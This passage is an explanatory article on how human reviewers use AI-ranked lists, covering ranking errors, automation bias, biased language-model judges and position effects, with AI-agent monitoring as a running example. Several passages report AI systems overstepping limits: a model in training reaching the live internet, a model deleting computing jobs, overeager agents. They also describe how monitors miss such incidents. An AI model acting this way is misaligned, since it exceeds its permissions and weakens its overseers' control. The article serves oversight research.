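# How people act on lists ranked by AI, and how the presentation of a ranking changes their decisions

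## What a ranked list asks of the person who uses it

A ranked list is a set of items that a system has put in order, starting with the one it rates most urgent or most suitable. AI systems make such lists for security analysts, radiologists, recruiters and the staff who check how other AI systems behave. These people usually have more items than they can read closely, so the order largely determines which ones they read. It can also affect how they judge the items they open.

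Suppose a company uses a monitoring system to check records of what its AI agents do. These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or running code with little supervision. In one week the system flags 200 records, of which 10 are real incidents and 190 are harmless. One reviewer has time to read 40. If the reviewer reads them in random order, they will see 2 real incidents on average (40 × 10/200), and in about one such week out of ten they will see none. If the system also ranks the records and places 7 of the 10 incidents in the first 40, the reviewer will see those 7, and the other 3 will be among the 160 unread records. A random order would place seven or more incidents in the first 40 only about six times in 10,000.

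The numbers are invented, but companies do work this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. AI monitors read records of the company's internal use of its models, a second stage discards common false alarms and highlights the most worrying actions, and researchers read about 50 records a week by hand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next such report, gives the same weekly figure. The second stage removes 95% of the first stage's flags for one group of monitors, including some that matter. The monitors flagged two incidents in which the model had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the second stage's emphasis on more serious kinds of risk.

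Seven out of ten may be too high. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of language models that answer financial questions, assumed that a reviewer had time to check 20% of the answers, the same share as 40 of 200. Rankings based on the models' outputs put 7–25% of the confidently wrong answers in the top 20%, and rankings based on the models' internal activity put 26–40% there. A random fifth of the answers would contain 20% of the confidently wrong ones on average, so the weakest of these rankings did worse than choosing answers at random. This can happen because an answer that looks certain falls far down a list sorted by visible uncertainty.

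### Three tasks

People can do three different things with the same 200 records.

A person can use a ranked list to choose one item. A team leader with ten minutes before a call may want only the most serious incident of the week, just as an employer with one vacancy wants one candidate. The leader opens a few incident records near the top, compares them and stops. The order of the other records does not matter for this task, as long as the few that the leader opens include a serious one.

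A person using a ranked list can choose a shortlist of fixed length, such as five records for a weekly meeting or five candidates to interview. Whether an item is chosen then depends on what else is in the list. A record that would be chosen in a quiet week can be left out in a busy one, and a weak record can be chosen when there is nothing better.

A reviewer can also work through the list as a queue, deciding separately whether to escalate or close each record. There is no fixed number of places to fill, so the right number of escalations may be ten or zero. The reviewer also has to decide when to stop. A reviewer who reaches the end may catch every incident even if the order is bad, but the order still affects how long each incident waits. That wait varies widely in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*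 reports that when a model under training reached the live internet, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found human review at Anthropic running days behind.

The 200-flag case is a queue with a limit. Much of the evidence about ranked lists comes from people choosing one item, so it may not apply to this case.

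### Scores, flags and verdicts

The score is the number that the system gives an item, and the rank is the item's place after sorting by score. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on finding errors in databases of values mined from scientific literature, has a compact example of how scores, flags and ranks hang together. Three checks each give a record a score: one uses physics, one uses consensus, and one uses a model. Each check has its own threshold. The method divides every score by its threshold and keeps the largest result:

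S = max(physics score ÷ physics threshold, consensus score ÷ consensus threshold, model score ÷ model threshold)

If S is above 1, at least one check has exceeded its threshold and the record gets a flag. Reviewers then read records in decreasing order of S, which reduces an audit of ten thousand records to a few hundred.

Converting scores to ranks discards some information. Records with S of 3.0, 1.4 and 1.3 are ranked 1, 2 and 3, and those ranks don't show that the first record scored far higher than the other two. A list also has a top-ranked record even in a week when nothing went wrong.

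In the 200-flag case, a threshold on the score produced the 200 flags, but the length of the reviewer's working week sets the cut-off after the 40th record. Records 40 and 41 may have almost the same score. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, distinguish filtering, which removes alerts before an analyst sees them, from prioritising, which puts the remaining alerts in order. When reading time is fixed, prioritising has much the same effect as filtering on everything below the cut-off. The survey defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts that never receive a decision. Here it is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

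A flag is a system's mark that an item needs a person's attention. It is weaker than a verdict, which is the system's stated conclusion about the item, such as "malicious". OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, states that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. A reviewer therefore needs evidence beyond the flag before treating the agent as guilty. Diario TI reports that Google DeepMind found most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, with no hostile intent.

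### Prevalence, precision and recall

Prevalence is the share of items in a set that are real cases. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the system flagged. For a ranked list, people compute precision and recall at a cut-off, counting every item above it as flagged.

| Set of records | Records | Real incidents | Share that are real | Share of the 10 incidents |
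|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged records | 200 | 10 | 5% | 100% |
| 40 in random order (average) | 40 | 2 | 5% | 20% |
| First 40 in the ranking | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | 70% |
| Remaining 160 | 160 | 3 | 1.9% | 30% |

The ranking more than triples precision, from 5% to 17.5%, but 33 of the 40 records the reviewer reads are still harmless. A person who follows a good ranking therefore still spends most of the week on false alarms. True attacks can be much rarer in real queues. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, about one in fifty batches of 200 alerts would contain one. They also recommend scoring a ranking at a cut-off that matches the analysts' daily caseload, which seems right because a reviewer who reads 40 records gains nothing from good sorting between places 100 and 200.

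Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to check records the system did not pick out. The 70% in the table counts only incidents among the 200 flags, so it leaves out any incident the monitor never flagged. Even within the flags, a small check reveals little about recall. If the reviewer drew 16 of the 160 leftover records at random, there would be a 73% chance of finding none of the three incidents.

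One remedy is to deliberately sample from both sides of the line. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three AI judges of agent behaviour by reading ten records for each: four that the judge had marked positive, three negative and three borderline. The person did not see the judge's verdicts. The study then weighted the results to represent the full set of records. Ten records per judge is very few, but the design is sound. Anthropic likewise says that, for some of its manual checks, it picked a substantial minority of the records by random sampling, text search and other methods that do not depend on a model's scores.

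The arithmetic so far covers only examination, which means looking at an item closely enough to judge it. A reviewer can examine an incident and still not recognise it. One who examines all 40 records but recognises only 80% of real incidents will find 5.6 of the 7 on average. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) distinguishes coverage (whether anyone reviewed the case) from judgment (whether the review caught the problem). In that study, a simulation with language models in all the roles, limiting the auditor's capacity cut coverage from 100% to 65.6%, while judgment on the reviewed cases stayed about the same, at 81.6% without the limit and 85.7% with it. Human reviewers may well behave differently, but the distinction is useful for them too, because changing the order of a list could affect either coverage or judgment.

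### When following the order is reasonable

A record from the first 40 is about nine times as likely to be a real incident as one from the remaining 160, so favoring the top of the list is not in itself a mistake. A reviewer has good reason to open record 5 before record 150 and to expect more from it. It is also reasonable to want stronger evidence before calling record 150 an incident, because real incidents are rarer in that part of the list.

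The same reasoning applies to computer advice in general, to an extent that depends on the quality of the advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which software gave warnings to people prescribing drugs. Correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If the error rate without advice was the same in both kinds of case, such software would reduce total errors once it was right about 60% of the time. Someone who relies on a system that is right 95% of the time will sometimes make mistakes because of it, but will still do better than by ignoring it.

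What needs a name is the part of the effect that goes beyond this. Distortion is a change in decisions caused by presentation that the information carried by the ranking does not justify. As a sum:

distortion = observed change in decisions − change that the ranking's information justifies

Suppose 60% of reviewers escalate an ambiguous record when it is ranked 3rd, and 35% escalate the same record when it is ranked 35th. The observed change is 25 percentage points. If the ranking's track record justifies a change of 10 points, the distortion is 15 points. The distortion can also be negative, which means reviewers rely on the ranking less than its track record justifies.

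Ordinary records of what reviewers did are not enough to estimate the first term. Suppose a reviewer escalates seven of the first 40 records, then finds an extra day, reads records 41 to 80, and escalates one. There may have been only one incident in the second group, or there may have been two and the reviewer, tired or expecting little, closed one of them. Knowing the truth about every record helps only partly, because the system often scores incidents low when their signs are faint, and faint signs are hard for people to spot too. Position and difficulty therefore vary together, and more data of this kind cannot separate their effects without further assumptions.

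An experiment can separate the effect of an item's place from the effect of the item itself by changing the place and keeping the item the same. The experimenter can shuffle the list for some reviewers, reverse it, or swap just two records. If the experimenter randomly assigns enough reviewers to see the same record at place 3 or place 35, any difference in their decisions beyond sampling error must come from the record's place.

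Reviewers who believe that a shuffled list is a real ranking have some reason to favour its top, so not all of their response is distortion. To isolate the distortion, an experimenter can tell reviewers that the order is random, in which case it should not change their decisions. Alternatively, the experimenter can tell them how good the ranking is and work out what a reviewer who used that fact correctly would do. Many experiments do neither, so they measure the effect of position well enough but don't show how much of it is distortion.

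### Automation bias

One source of distortion is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. The term comes from an older line of research that began with aircraft cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which they fail to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it.

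*Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Skitka that shows both errors and the benefit that comes with them. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft through 100 events, and half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Over all 100 events, however, the group with the aid made more correct responses (88.67 against 83.68). Relying on the aid was sensible overall, but following it when the instruments contradicted it was still a mistake.

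Skitka's aid gave prompts and did not sort anything, so her figures don't measure the size of the effect in a ranked list, but the same two errors occur there. A reviewer makes a commission error by escalating a harmless record because the system ranked it second, even though the text shows an agent following instructions. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system ranked the record low or didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer might open record 38, skim it because of its low rank, and close an incident that a careful reading would have caught. Running out of time after 40 records and never opening record 41 is not an omission error in this sense, because the cause was lack of time.

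## How AI systems produce a ranking, and the errors it carries

Most systems score each item alone or compare items in pairs, combine the results into one number per item, sort by that number, break ties and set a cut-off. Any of these steps can put items in the wrong order before a person sees the list. For example, if a person reads only the first 40 records and the system has wrongly placed an incident below them, even careful reading will not find it.

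### Scoring items one at a time

In the older case of security alerts, detection software assigns each alert a severity, and the simplest ranking sorts by it. Ndichu and colleagues report that studies of security teams find this inadequate. Many production systems therefore combine severity with signals such as the importance of the affected machine, how unusual the user's behaviour is, and whether the alert matches traces of known attacks.

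Someone has to decide how much each signal counts. Suppose alert A has a severity of 8 out of 10 and comes from a spare test machine with an importance of 2. Alert B has a severity of 5 and comes from a payroll server with an importance of 9. Ranking by severity alone puts A first. If the two signals count equally, A scores 5 and B scores 7, so B comes first. If severity counts for 80% of the score, A is first again, by 6.8 to 5.8. A company that keeps no list of its machines has no importance figure to enter, and such companies will probably gain little from advanced ranking models, according to the survey.

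The newer case is testing AI models. Petri, a free auditing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one language model (the auditor) to hold long conversations with the model being tested. A third model, the judge, then grades each transcript. According to the documentation of the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with over 170 test scenarios. The judge's grades run from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, with a written justification that cites particular messages.

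Anyone who wants to read the worst transcripts first has to combine each transcript's 38 grades into one score. Suppose one transcript gets a 9 for deception and a 1 on everything else, while another gets a 3 on everything. The averages are 1.2 and 3.0, so sorting by average puts the mildly odd transcript above the deceptive one. Sorting by highest grade puts the deceptive one first, which seems better for finding serious incidents, but a transcript's place then depends on a single grade being right. On a few of Petri's dimensions, a high grade means admirable behaviour, so a plain average would also move good conduct towards the top of a worst-first list.

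The people who publish these tools expect humans to check the results. Anthropic describes the judge's scores as a way to bring the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers. It calls such metrics "inherently reductive" and says they are most valuable when combined with careful reading. In Petri's viewer, a reader can click from a score to the transcript and the messages behind the score. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, used language-model reviewers to look for cheating in its tests because there were too many transcripts for people to read them all.

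UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises evaluators to check a subset of automated results against a ground truth. One person is enough for an objective question, such as whether the code was valid, but a subjective question, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several. For Inspect Scout, a related tool for searching transcripts, Meridian Labs suggests reading existing transcripts, choosing good examples and recording the correct answer for each. These checks are useful, but they test the labels on individual transcripts, and a system can label transcripts well and still rank them poorly. Hand-picked examples are also likely to be clearer than the borderline transcripts whose positions in the ranking are most uncertain.

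### Ties and cut-offs

A ten-point scale makes ties unavoidable. If a judge grades 170 transcripts, at least 17 must share a grade. Suppose a reviewer has time for 40 transcripts, 30 have a grade of 8 or more, and another 25 have a 7. The reviewer will read only ten of those 25, and the tie-breaking rule determines which ten. If the software leaves tied items in order of arrival, the reviewer will always miss the ones from the end of the week. Breaking ties at random avoids this pattern, and a second score can do better if it is informative.

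An ordinary software bug can put a ranking in the wrong order. Meridian Labs (2026) lists a fix to Scout that makes its viewer sort results properly by the type of value. The entry gives no details, but a common bug of this kind is sorting numbers as text, which places a score of 10 between 1 and 2.

A cut-off based on a score threshold can fail even when the order is nearly perfect. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small cybersecurity model that scores documents for hidden instructions planted by an attacker. The model scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document 99.8% of the time, but only 21 of 165 attacks reached the threshold of 0.5 that the author had set in advance. A larger model from the same series ordered the documents slightly less well, at 96.9%, but caught 145 of the attacks at the same threshold. Neither model flagged any of the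 70 harmless documents. A score of 0.5 evidently meant something different for each model, so a threshold that works for one may be useless for the other.

### Comparing items in pairs

A judge can also compare two items at a time and choose the better or the worse. The judge then doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means, but the comparisons take far more work. Two hundred records make 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Asking a model to sort the whole list at once takes less work, but *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that most models with fewer than 40 billion parameters had trouble producing a valid ranking of even four items.

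The usual way to turn pairwise results into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73%. A program looks for the scores that best fit all the recorded results. It can count a tie as half a win for each side.

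The formula does not account for the order in which the judge saw the two items, which can strongly affect the judge's choice. Suppose two transcripts are equally serious, but the judge picks whichever comes first 90% of the time. If transcript A comes first in seven of every ten comparisons, it will win 66% of them (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the model will give it the higher score.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied this problem in 65,208 published judgments by language models. The most extreme judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of comparisons when it saw the same two answers in both orders. Their method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, the chance that the judge picks the first item becomes

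P(first item wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(γ × score difference + β))

Here γ is the sensitivity of the judge's choices to real differences in quality, and β is its preference for the answer listed first. The full method also adjusts for answer length and for whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family.

A common remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. Two equally good items then each win half the time, but the averaged results are still less sensitive to differences in quality than an unbiased judge's would be. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal items 90% of the time, and an otherwise identical unbiased judge would prefer the better of two other items 73% of the time. The biased judge picks that better item in 96% of comparisons when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, which averages to 60%. The better item still leads, but the smaller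 margin makes it easier for chance to reverse the order.

For items of nearly equal quality, a judge's measured sensitivity falls to about 1 − D² of its true value, where D is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the first item minus the share in which it picks the second. In this example D is 0.8, which leaves 36%. Liu and colleagues tested this rule on held-out data and found a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and observed losses on a logarithmic scale. The loss matters when a ranking combines several judges, because a program that gives less weight to insensitive judges may discount one that can tell good answers from bad but strongly favors the first item shown.

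The correction changed a result on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for language models. Without a term for position, the ranking computed from the judges' comparisons had claude-v1 first among six models and GPT-4 second. Adding the term swapped those two, and all six places then matched a ranking based on 1,689 human votes. The uncorrected order was already close to the human one (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 1.00 after the correction), but someone using it to pick only the best model would have chosen claude-v1 instead of GPT-4.

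The test covered only six models from 2023, but adding position improved predictions of new judgments on all four datasets, cutting prediction error by 14–23%. In simulations with 10,000 judgments, the full method found the true best candidate in 96 of 100 runs, while a version that corrected only for answer length found it in 12. The simulated judges had exactly the kinds of bias that the method corrects, so that gap probably overstates the gain in practice.

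Some errors remain no matter how much data is collected. If all the judges and candidates come from two families of models, the data cannot show whether one family is better or whether each judge favours or penalises models from its own family, because different combinations of quality and bias predict exactly the same results. Adding a judge from a third family would help to separate quality from bias.

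### Grading in batches

Developers sometimes put several items into one request to save money, and the items in a batch can then affect each other's grades. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, using documents that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were all graded 0 or all graded 3, followed by four or eight documents graded 2. The documents graded 2 were the same whether the batch opened with 0s or 3s. If the models graded each document independently, the opening documents would not change the grades they gave the later ones.

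GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller LLaMa2 model graded later documents in a batch lower when the first ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant. Earlier research had found this effect, called threshold priming, in human assessors. The largest model in the open LLaMa2 family, with 70 billion parameters, showed the effect only when four documents followed four. There was no clear difference when eight followed four, and a slight reversal when eight followed eight (p = 0.049). A correction that assumed the usual direction would therefore have made this model's grades worse in the longest batches.

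Two equally serious transcripts can get different ranks because of the other transcripts in their batches. If one is in a batch with several alarming transcripts and the other is in a batch of harmless ones, the second is likely to get the higher grade, and the reviewer may never reach the first. The reviewer can't see this from the finished list, since sorting breaks up the batches.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce priming by telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. They tested ten personality prompts on three models, in eight set-ups each, and counted the set-ups in which the difference between the two kinds of batch was smaller than without a personality prompt. Which prompts worked depended on the model. Imitating a highly agreeable person reduced priming in all eight set-ups for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. Imitating a highly conscientious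 person reduced it in five set-ups for GPT-3.5 and in none for the larger Llama 3 model.

GPT-3.5's best result, six out of eight for a personality low in neuroticism, is weak evidence. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least one of ten prompts would do that well about 79% of the time. The Llama models' scores of eight out of eight are harder to attribute to chance. But the study did not measure whether the grades became more accurate, and a model that gave every document the same grade would show no priming. Petri's design suggests the simpler precaution of grading each transcript separately, which costs more but keeps other transcripts from affecting the grade. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

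### A ranking that did worse than chance

Biased judges usually make a ranking less useful but not worthless. Mayoral-Vilches, however, reports a case in which the ranking was worse than none. The test used about 1.59 million security alerts from six computer environments, grouped by machine, type of alert and five-minute period. Of the resulting 47,064 groups, 1,621 had labels linking them to attack events. The model ranked the groups, and a simulated reviewer had time for about a quarter of them each hour, or 12,030 in total.

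| How the system chose 12,030 groups | Labelled groups found | Share of all 1,621 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ranking | about 97 | 6.0% |
| Random order (expected) | about 414 | about 26% |
| Number of alerts in the group | about 687 | 42.4% |

Counting the alerts in each group found about seven times as many labelled groups as the model did. Bigger models from the same series did little better, reaching at most 8.1%. The models probably did poorly because they were given only the type of alert and a rough count. After standardisation, the 47,064 groups had just 181 distinct descriptions. On average, 260 groups shared each description and so had the same score, which means tie-breaking must have decided much of the order. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence against ranking from descriptions with so little information. A model that was also given information about the machine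 and its user might do much better.

In this ranking, about 0.8% of the groups above the cut-off had an attack label, compared with about 4.4% of those below it, so labelled groups were roughly five times as common in the part the analyst did not read. An analyst who trusted the order could easily see few attacks in the top quarter of the list and wrongly conclude that the rest contained even fewer. Missing 94% of the labelled groups does not necessarily mean missing 94% of the attacks, because one attack can produce many groups. One of the larger models found only 7.8% of the labelled groups, but these included at least one from 30 of the 48 attack stages in the data.

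The company could find the problem by checking a random sample from each side of the cut-off. On average, 100 groups from below it would include four or five with attack labels, while 100 from above it would include about one. Comparing the ranking with a simple rule, such as counting, would take even less work if the company has some labelled data.

### What a rank leaves out

Even an unbiased ranking can look more precise than it is. For example, a judge might grade four transcripts several times each in a busy week and four others in a quiet week, and the software might then average the grades.

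| Rank | Score in the busy week | Score in the quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

In the busy week, the ranks don't show that the second and third transcripts are 0.1 points apart while the third and fourth are 2.9 apart. Suppose too that the scores in the table are the judge's true long-run averages, and that one week's average typically differs from the true one by half a point (a standard deviation of 0.5). If the company repeated the grading, the top three would keep the same order only about 23% of the time, compared with 17% if they were exactly tied. The transcript with the highest true average would come first about 42% of the time. Two transcripts would need to be about 1.2 points apart for their order to hold in 95% of repeats. A display could group the top three in one band instead of numbering them separately.

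An AI judge can give roughly the right scores and still produce the wrong order. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and language models grade 70 short research proposals and rank those that addressed the same question. Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human scores, but it still differed substantially from people on which proposals were better. Some of this disagreement was systematic, because GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals that students had written with AI help, while the human reviewers did not.

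Collecting more judgments reduces random error but not bias. In the OSCAR simulations, Liu and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from a model that ignored the judges' biases. As the number of judgments grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong values, and the share that contained the true value fell from 55.3% to 36.3%.

The two weeks in the table have identical ranks, although the top transcript scored 7.2 in one and 2.2 in the other. A reviewer who sees only the ranks can't tell which week needs an urgent meeting. If the scores are grades on a fixed scale, the software can show them beside the ranks. This doesn't help with scores from pairwise comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between them. Adding ten points to every transcript's score would leave every predicted result unchanged, so no particular score means "harmless" or "serious".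 Finding out whether the top transcript is harmless requires reading it or grading it against a fixed standard.

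## How position decides which items are examined

Researchers who study web search describe how an item's place affects choices with the examination model, which treats every choice as two steps:

P(person chooses the item) = P(person examines that place) × P(person chooses the item once they have examined it)

The first factor, the examination rate, depends only on the place, and the second depends only on the item. Suppose 30% of the reviewers who examine a certain record escalate it. If the record is in first place and everyone looks there, 30% of all reviewers will escalate it. If it is in a place that only 40% of reviewers examine, 12% will, even though the record and the judgment of those who read it are the same.

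The reviewer who has time for only the first 40 of 200 records is an extreme case. The examination rate is 100% down to place 40 and zero below it, so nobody will escalate record 41, however alarming it is. When someone eventually reads every item, as radiologists do with a reordered hospital worklist, the rate is 100% at every place, and the model predicts that the order changes only how long each item waits.

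### Reading from the top until something will do

The examination model treats the rate at each place as fixed, whatever the other items are. That can't be right for a person who stops as soon as they find what they want. The cascade model describes such a person. They start at the top, examine each item in turn, and stop at the first satisfactory one. If r₁ is the chance that the first item satisfies them, r₂ the chance that the second does, and so on, then

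P(person examines place k) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ₋₁)

P(person chooses the item in place k) = rₖ × P(person examines place k)

If every item has a 30% chance of satisfying the person, they reach the fifth place 24% of the time (0.7⁴) and choose the fifth item 7% of the time. If only the first item's chance rises to 90%, they reach the fifth place just 3.4% of the time and choose the fifth item about 1% of the time. Under the examination model, changing the first item would not affect how often they choose the fifth.

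The cascade model suits someone who wants a single item and can tell when it is good enough, such as a team leader who needs one serious incident for a call. It is much less suited to people who compare items or skip around. In experiments with ranked product lists, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024, *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*) found that in 62% of the searches where people opened more than one product, they went back up the list to one they had passed over. Greminger (2021, *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*) notes that almost all users of a hotel site skipped some of the hotels above the ones they opened. The examination model allows for skipping, so it approximates this kind of browsing better, though it still misses the effect of a very good item at the top.

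### The Expedia experiment

Testing either model requires separating the effect of an item's position from that of its quality, which the travel site Expedia did in a field experiment. Between November 2012 and June 2013, it showed hotels in its usual order to some visitors and in random order to others. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of which used the random order. Visitors could see each hotel's price, stars and review score in the list, but had to click to see its full page, where they could book it.

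Position had a clear effect on clicks in the random lists. After adjusting for the hotels' features, Ursu found that hotels in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in place 21 or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10, 1.4 points for places 11 to 15 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

Position had no detectable effect on whether people bought an item after clicking on it. Purchases per click differed by 0.01 percentage points between the first five places and places 21 onward, with a standard error of 0.28. About 7% of clicks in the random lists led to a purchase, so the data rule out a large difference, but not one of half a percentage point in either direction. Trust bias, the tendency to judge an examined item more favourably because of its rank, would have produced more purchases per click near the top.

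In Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top did get more purchases per click. The random lists suggest that this was because Expedia put better hotels at the top. Without those lists, someone might have concluded that a high rank persuades people to buy.

Ursu also estimated the effect in money, using a model of how people decide whether to keep looking. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* gives an average position effect of $1.92, which is roughly how much each place further down the list adds to the cost of looking. Earlier estimates, which didn't use randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35.

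Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and its data overrepresented those that ended in a purchase. Comparisons between positions within the random lists should still hold, but the results may not apply to visitors who left without clicking. The finding about purchases may also depend on the setting. A person spending their own money, with photographs and reviews on the screen, has good evidence to judge by, whereas a reviewer with an ambiguous transcript has less and may rely more on its rank.

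Using the same data, Greminger found that position mattered more for cheap hotels and for those with other desirable features. The examination model predicts this pattern. If moving down the list cuts the examination rate from 100% to 40%, an item that people choose in 30% of examinations becomes 18 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while one that they choose in 5% becomes only 3 points less likely. A ranking error therefore does the most harm when it places a very good item low. Studies of search advertising have found instead that position matters less for popular advertisements. Greminger suggests that people using a general search engine often have a particular result in mind and will look for it wherever it is.

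### Effort and expectation

People might open the top items because looking further down takes effort, or because they expect the top items to be better. Clicks alone don't reveal which reason applies, because in economists' standard model of search, both affect which items people open first. Each unopened item in the model has a value based on what the person can already see, what they expect to find inside, and the effort of opening it. The person opens the item with the highest value first, and stops when the best item they have found beats the value of everything still unopened.

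Fong and her co-authors built their experiments on this model. Each product had a visible bonus, averaging 20 points, and a hidden bonus that people saw only after clicking. The hidden bonus averaged 40 points with a standard deviation of 12, and each click cost one point. With these numbers, a product with a visible bonus of 20 is worth opening unless the person has already found one worth more than about 72 points in total. If opening it cost two points, this threshold would fall to about 67. It would fall by the same amount if the cost stayed at one point but the person expected the hidden bonus to be 4.7 points lower. The two changes would have the same effect on which products the person opens and in what order.

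Fong and colleagues point out that Expedia's shuffled lists don't show whether position matters because of the effort of looking or because people expect better hotels near the top, since nobody told visitors that the order was random. Ursu had tried to rule out expectations by using advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which Expedia often placed in positions 5, 11, 17 and 23. An advertisement in position 5 pushes the fifth hotel into sixth place on the page, but the hotel is still fifth in Expedia's order. People were less likely to open a hotel when an advertisement pushed it down, and Ursu concluded that position works through the effort of looking. The test suggests that place on the page matters in its own right, but it doesn't rule out expectations, since people may base them on a hotel's place on the page and not on its rank among hotels. The advertisement may also draw attention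 away from what follows it.

In their first study, Fong and colleagues asked 961 people to choose one product from a list of ten, and to do this ten times with new products. One group had randomly ordered lists and knew the order was random. A second group also had random lists but no information about the order. A third group, also uninformed, had lists that tended to put the products with the highest hidden bonuses at the top.

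Even people who knew the order was random favoured products near the top. In the random lists, moving a product down one place reduced its chance of being opened by about as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. In the group that knew the order was random, all of this effect is distortion. Scrolling can't explain much of the effect, since all ten products fitted on a standard screen. The effect probably reflects a habit of reading from the top and paying less attention further down.

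When the top products really were better, the effect grew to 0.55 points per place. The groups behaved alike in the first task and diverged later, so people apparently learned from experience that the top products were worth opening. The 2024 draft attributed 65% of the gap between first and tenth place in this group to beliefs and 35% to effort. That split is only a rough guide, because Fong, Natan and Pantle have since dropped the model estimates for this study, according to the *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*. The accepted version of *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* still concludes that both causes exist.

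The stakes were only a few cents per choice. In a follow-up with about four times as much to gain from searching, people opened more products, but position affected them as much as before. The lists also had no label such as "recommended" or "most urgent", which may be why people did not start out believing that the top products were better. An analyst whose queue is sorted by urgency, by contrast, has been told that the top items are the most urgent.

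The two causes call for different remedies. If reviewers neglect the lower records because reading them takes effort, telling them that the records matter may do little. Making each record quicker to read or moving the important ones up would help. If reviewers expect to find nothing there, information about how well the ranking performs could change what they do, though no remedy is needed if that expectation is correct.

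The causes should also lead to different behaviour when the ranking changes. If a software update reversed a good ranking, people who favour the top out of habit or to save effort would keep starting there and read the worst items first. Those who favour it because they have learned that the top items are better should gradually move down the list, provided they find out that the better items are now lower down.

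A second study, with 3,533 people and lists of 20 products, tested a milder version. After five or ten tasks, the list changed without notice from a good order to a random one for some people, and for others to one that put the two products with the lowest hidden bonuses in the first two places. When the order became random at task 11, people opened the top product in that task as often as those who still had a good list, and 50% more often than those who knew from the start that their order was random. They adjusted over the next several tasks.

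This persistence can mislead anyone who measures position effects by briefly shuffling a list without telling people. Fong and colleagues estimated the effort of looking from the choices people made just after such a shuffle, attributing the whole position effect to effort. The estimated difference in effort between first and twentieth place was 1.8 times too large. The same approach predicted that putting the two worst products on top would reduce people's net gains by 3.3%, compared with 0.84% in a model that allowed for learning.

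People in the second study learned about one place at a time. Finding a high bonus in second place made them more likely to open the second product next time, but not the first or the third. A reviewer of security alerts may learn in a similar way. This would be a problem if an update moved real incidents from the top of the queue to the middle. The reviewer would notice that the top had become less useful, but would have no experience of finding incidents at place 90 and so no reason to look there. Telling reviewers when the ranking has changed takes little effort and would at least give them a reason to look.

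### Stopping when there are enough

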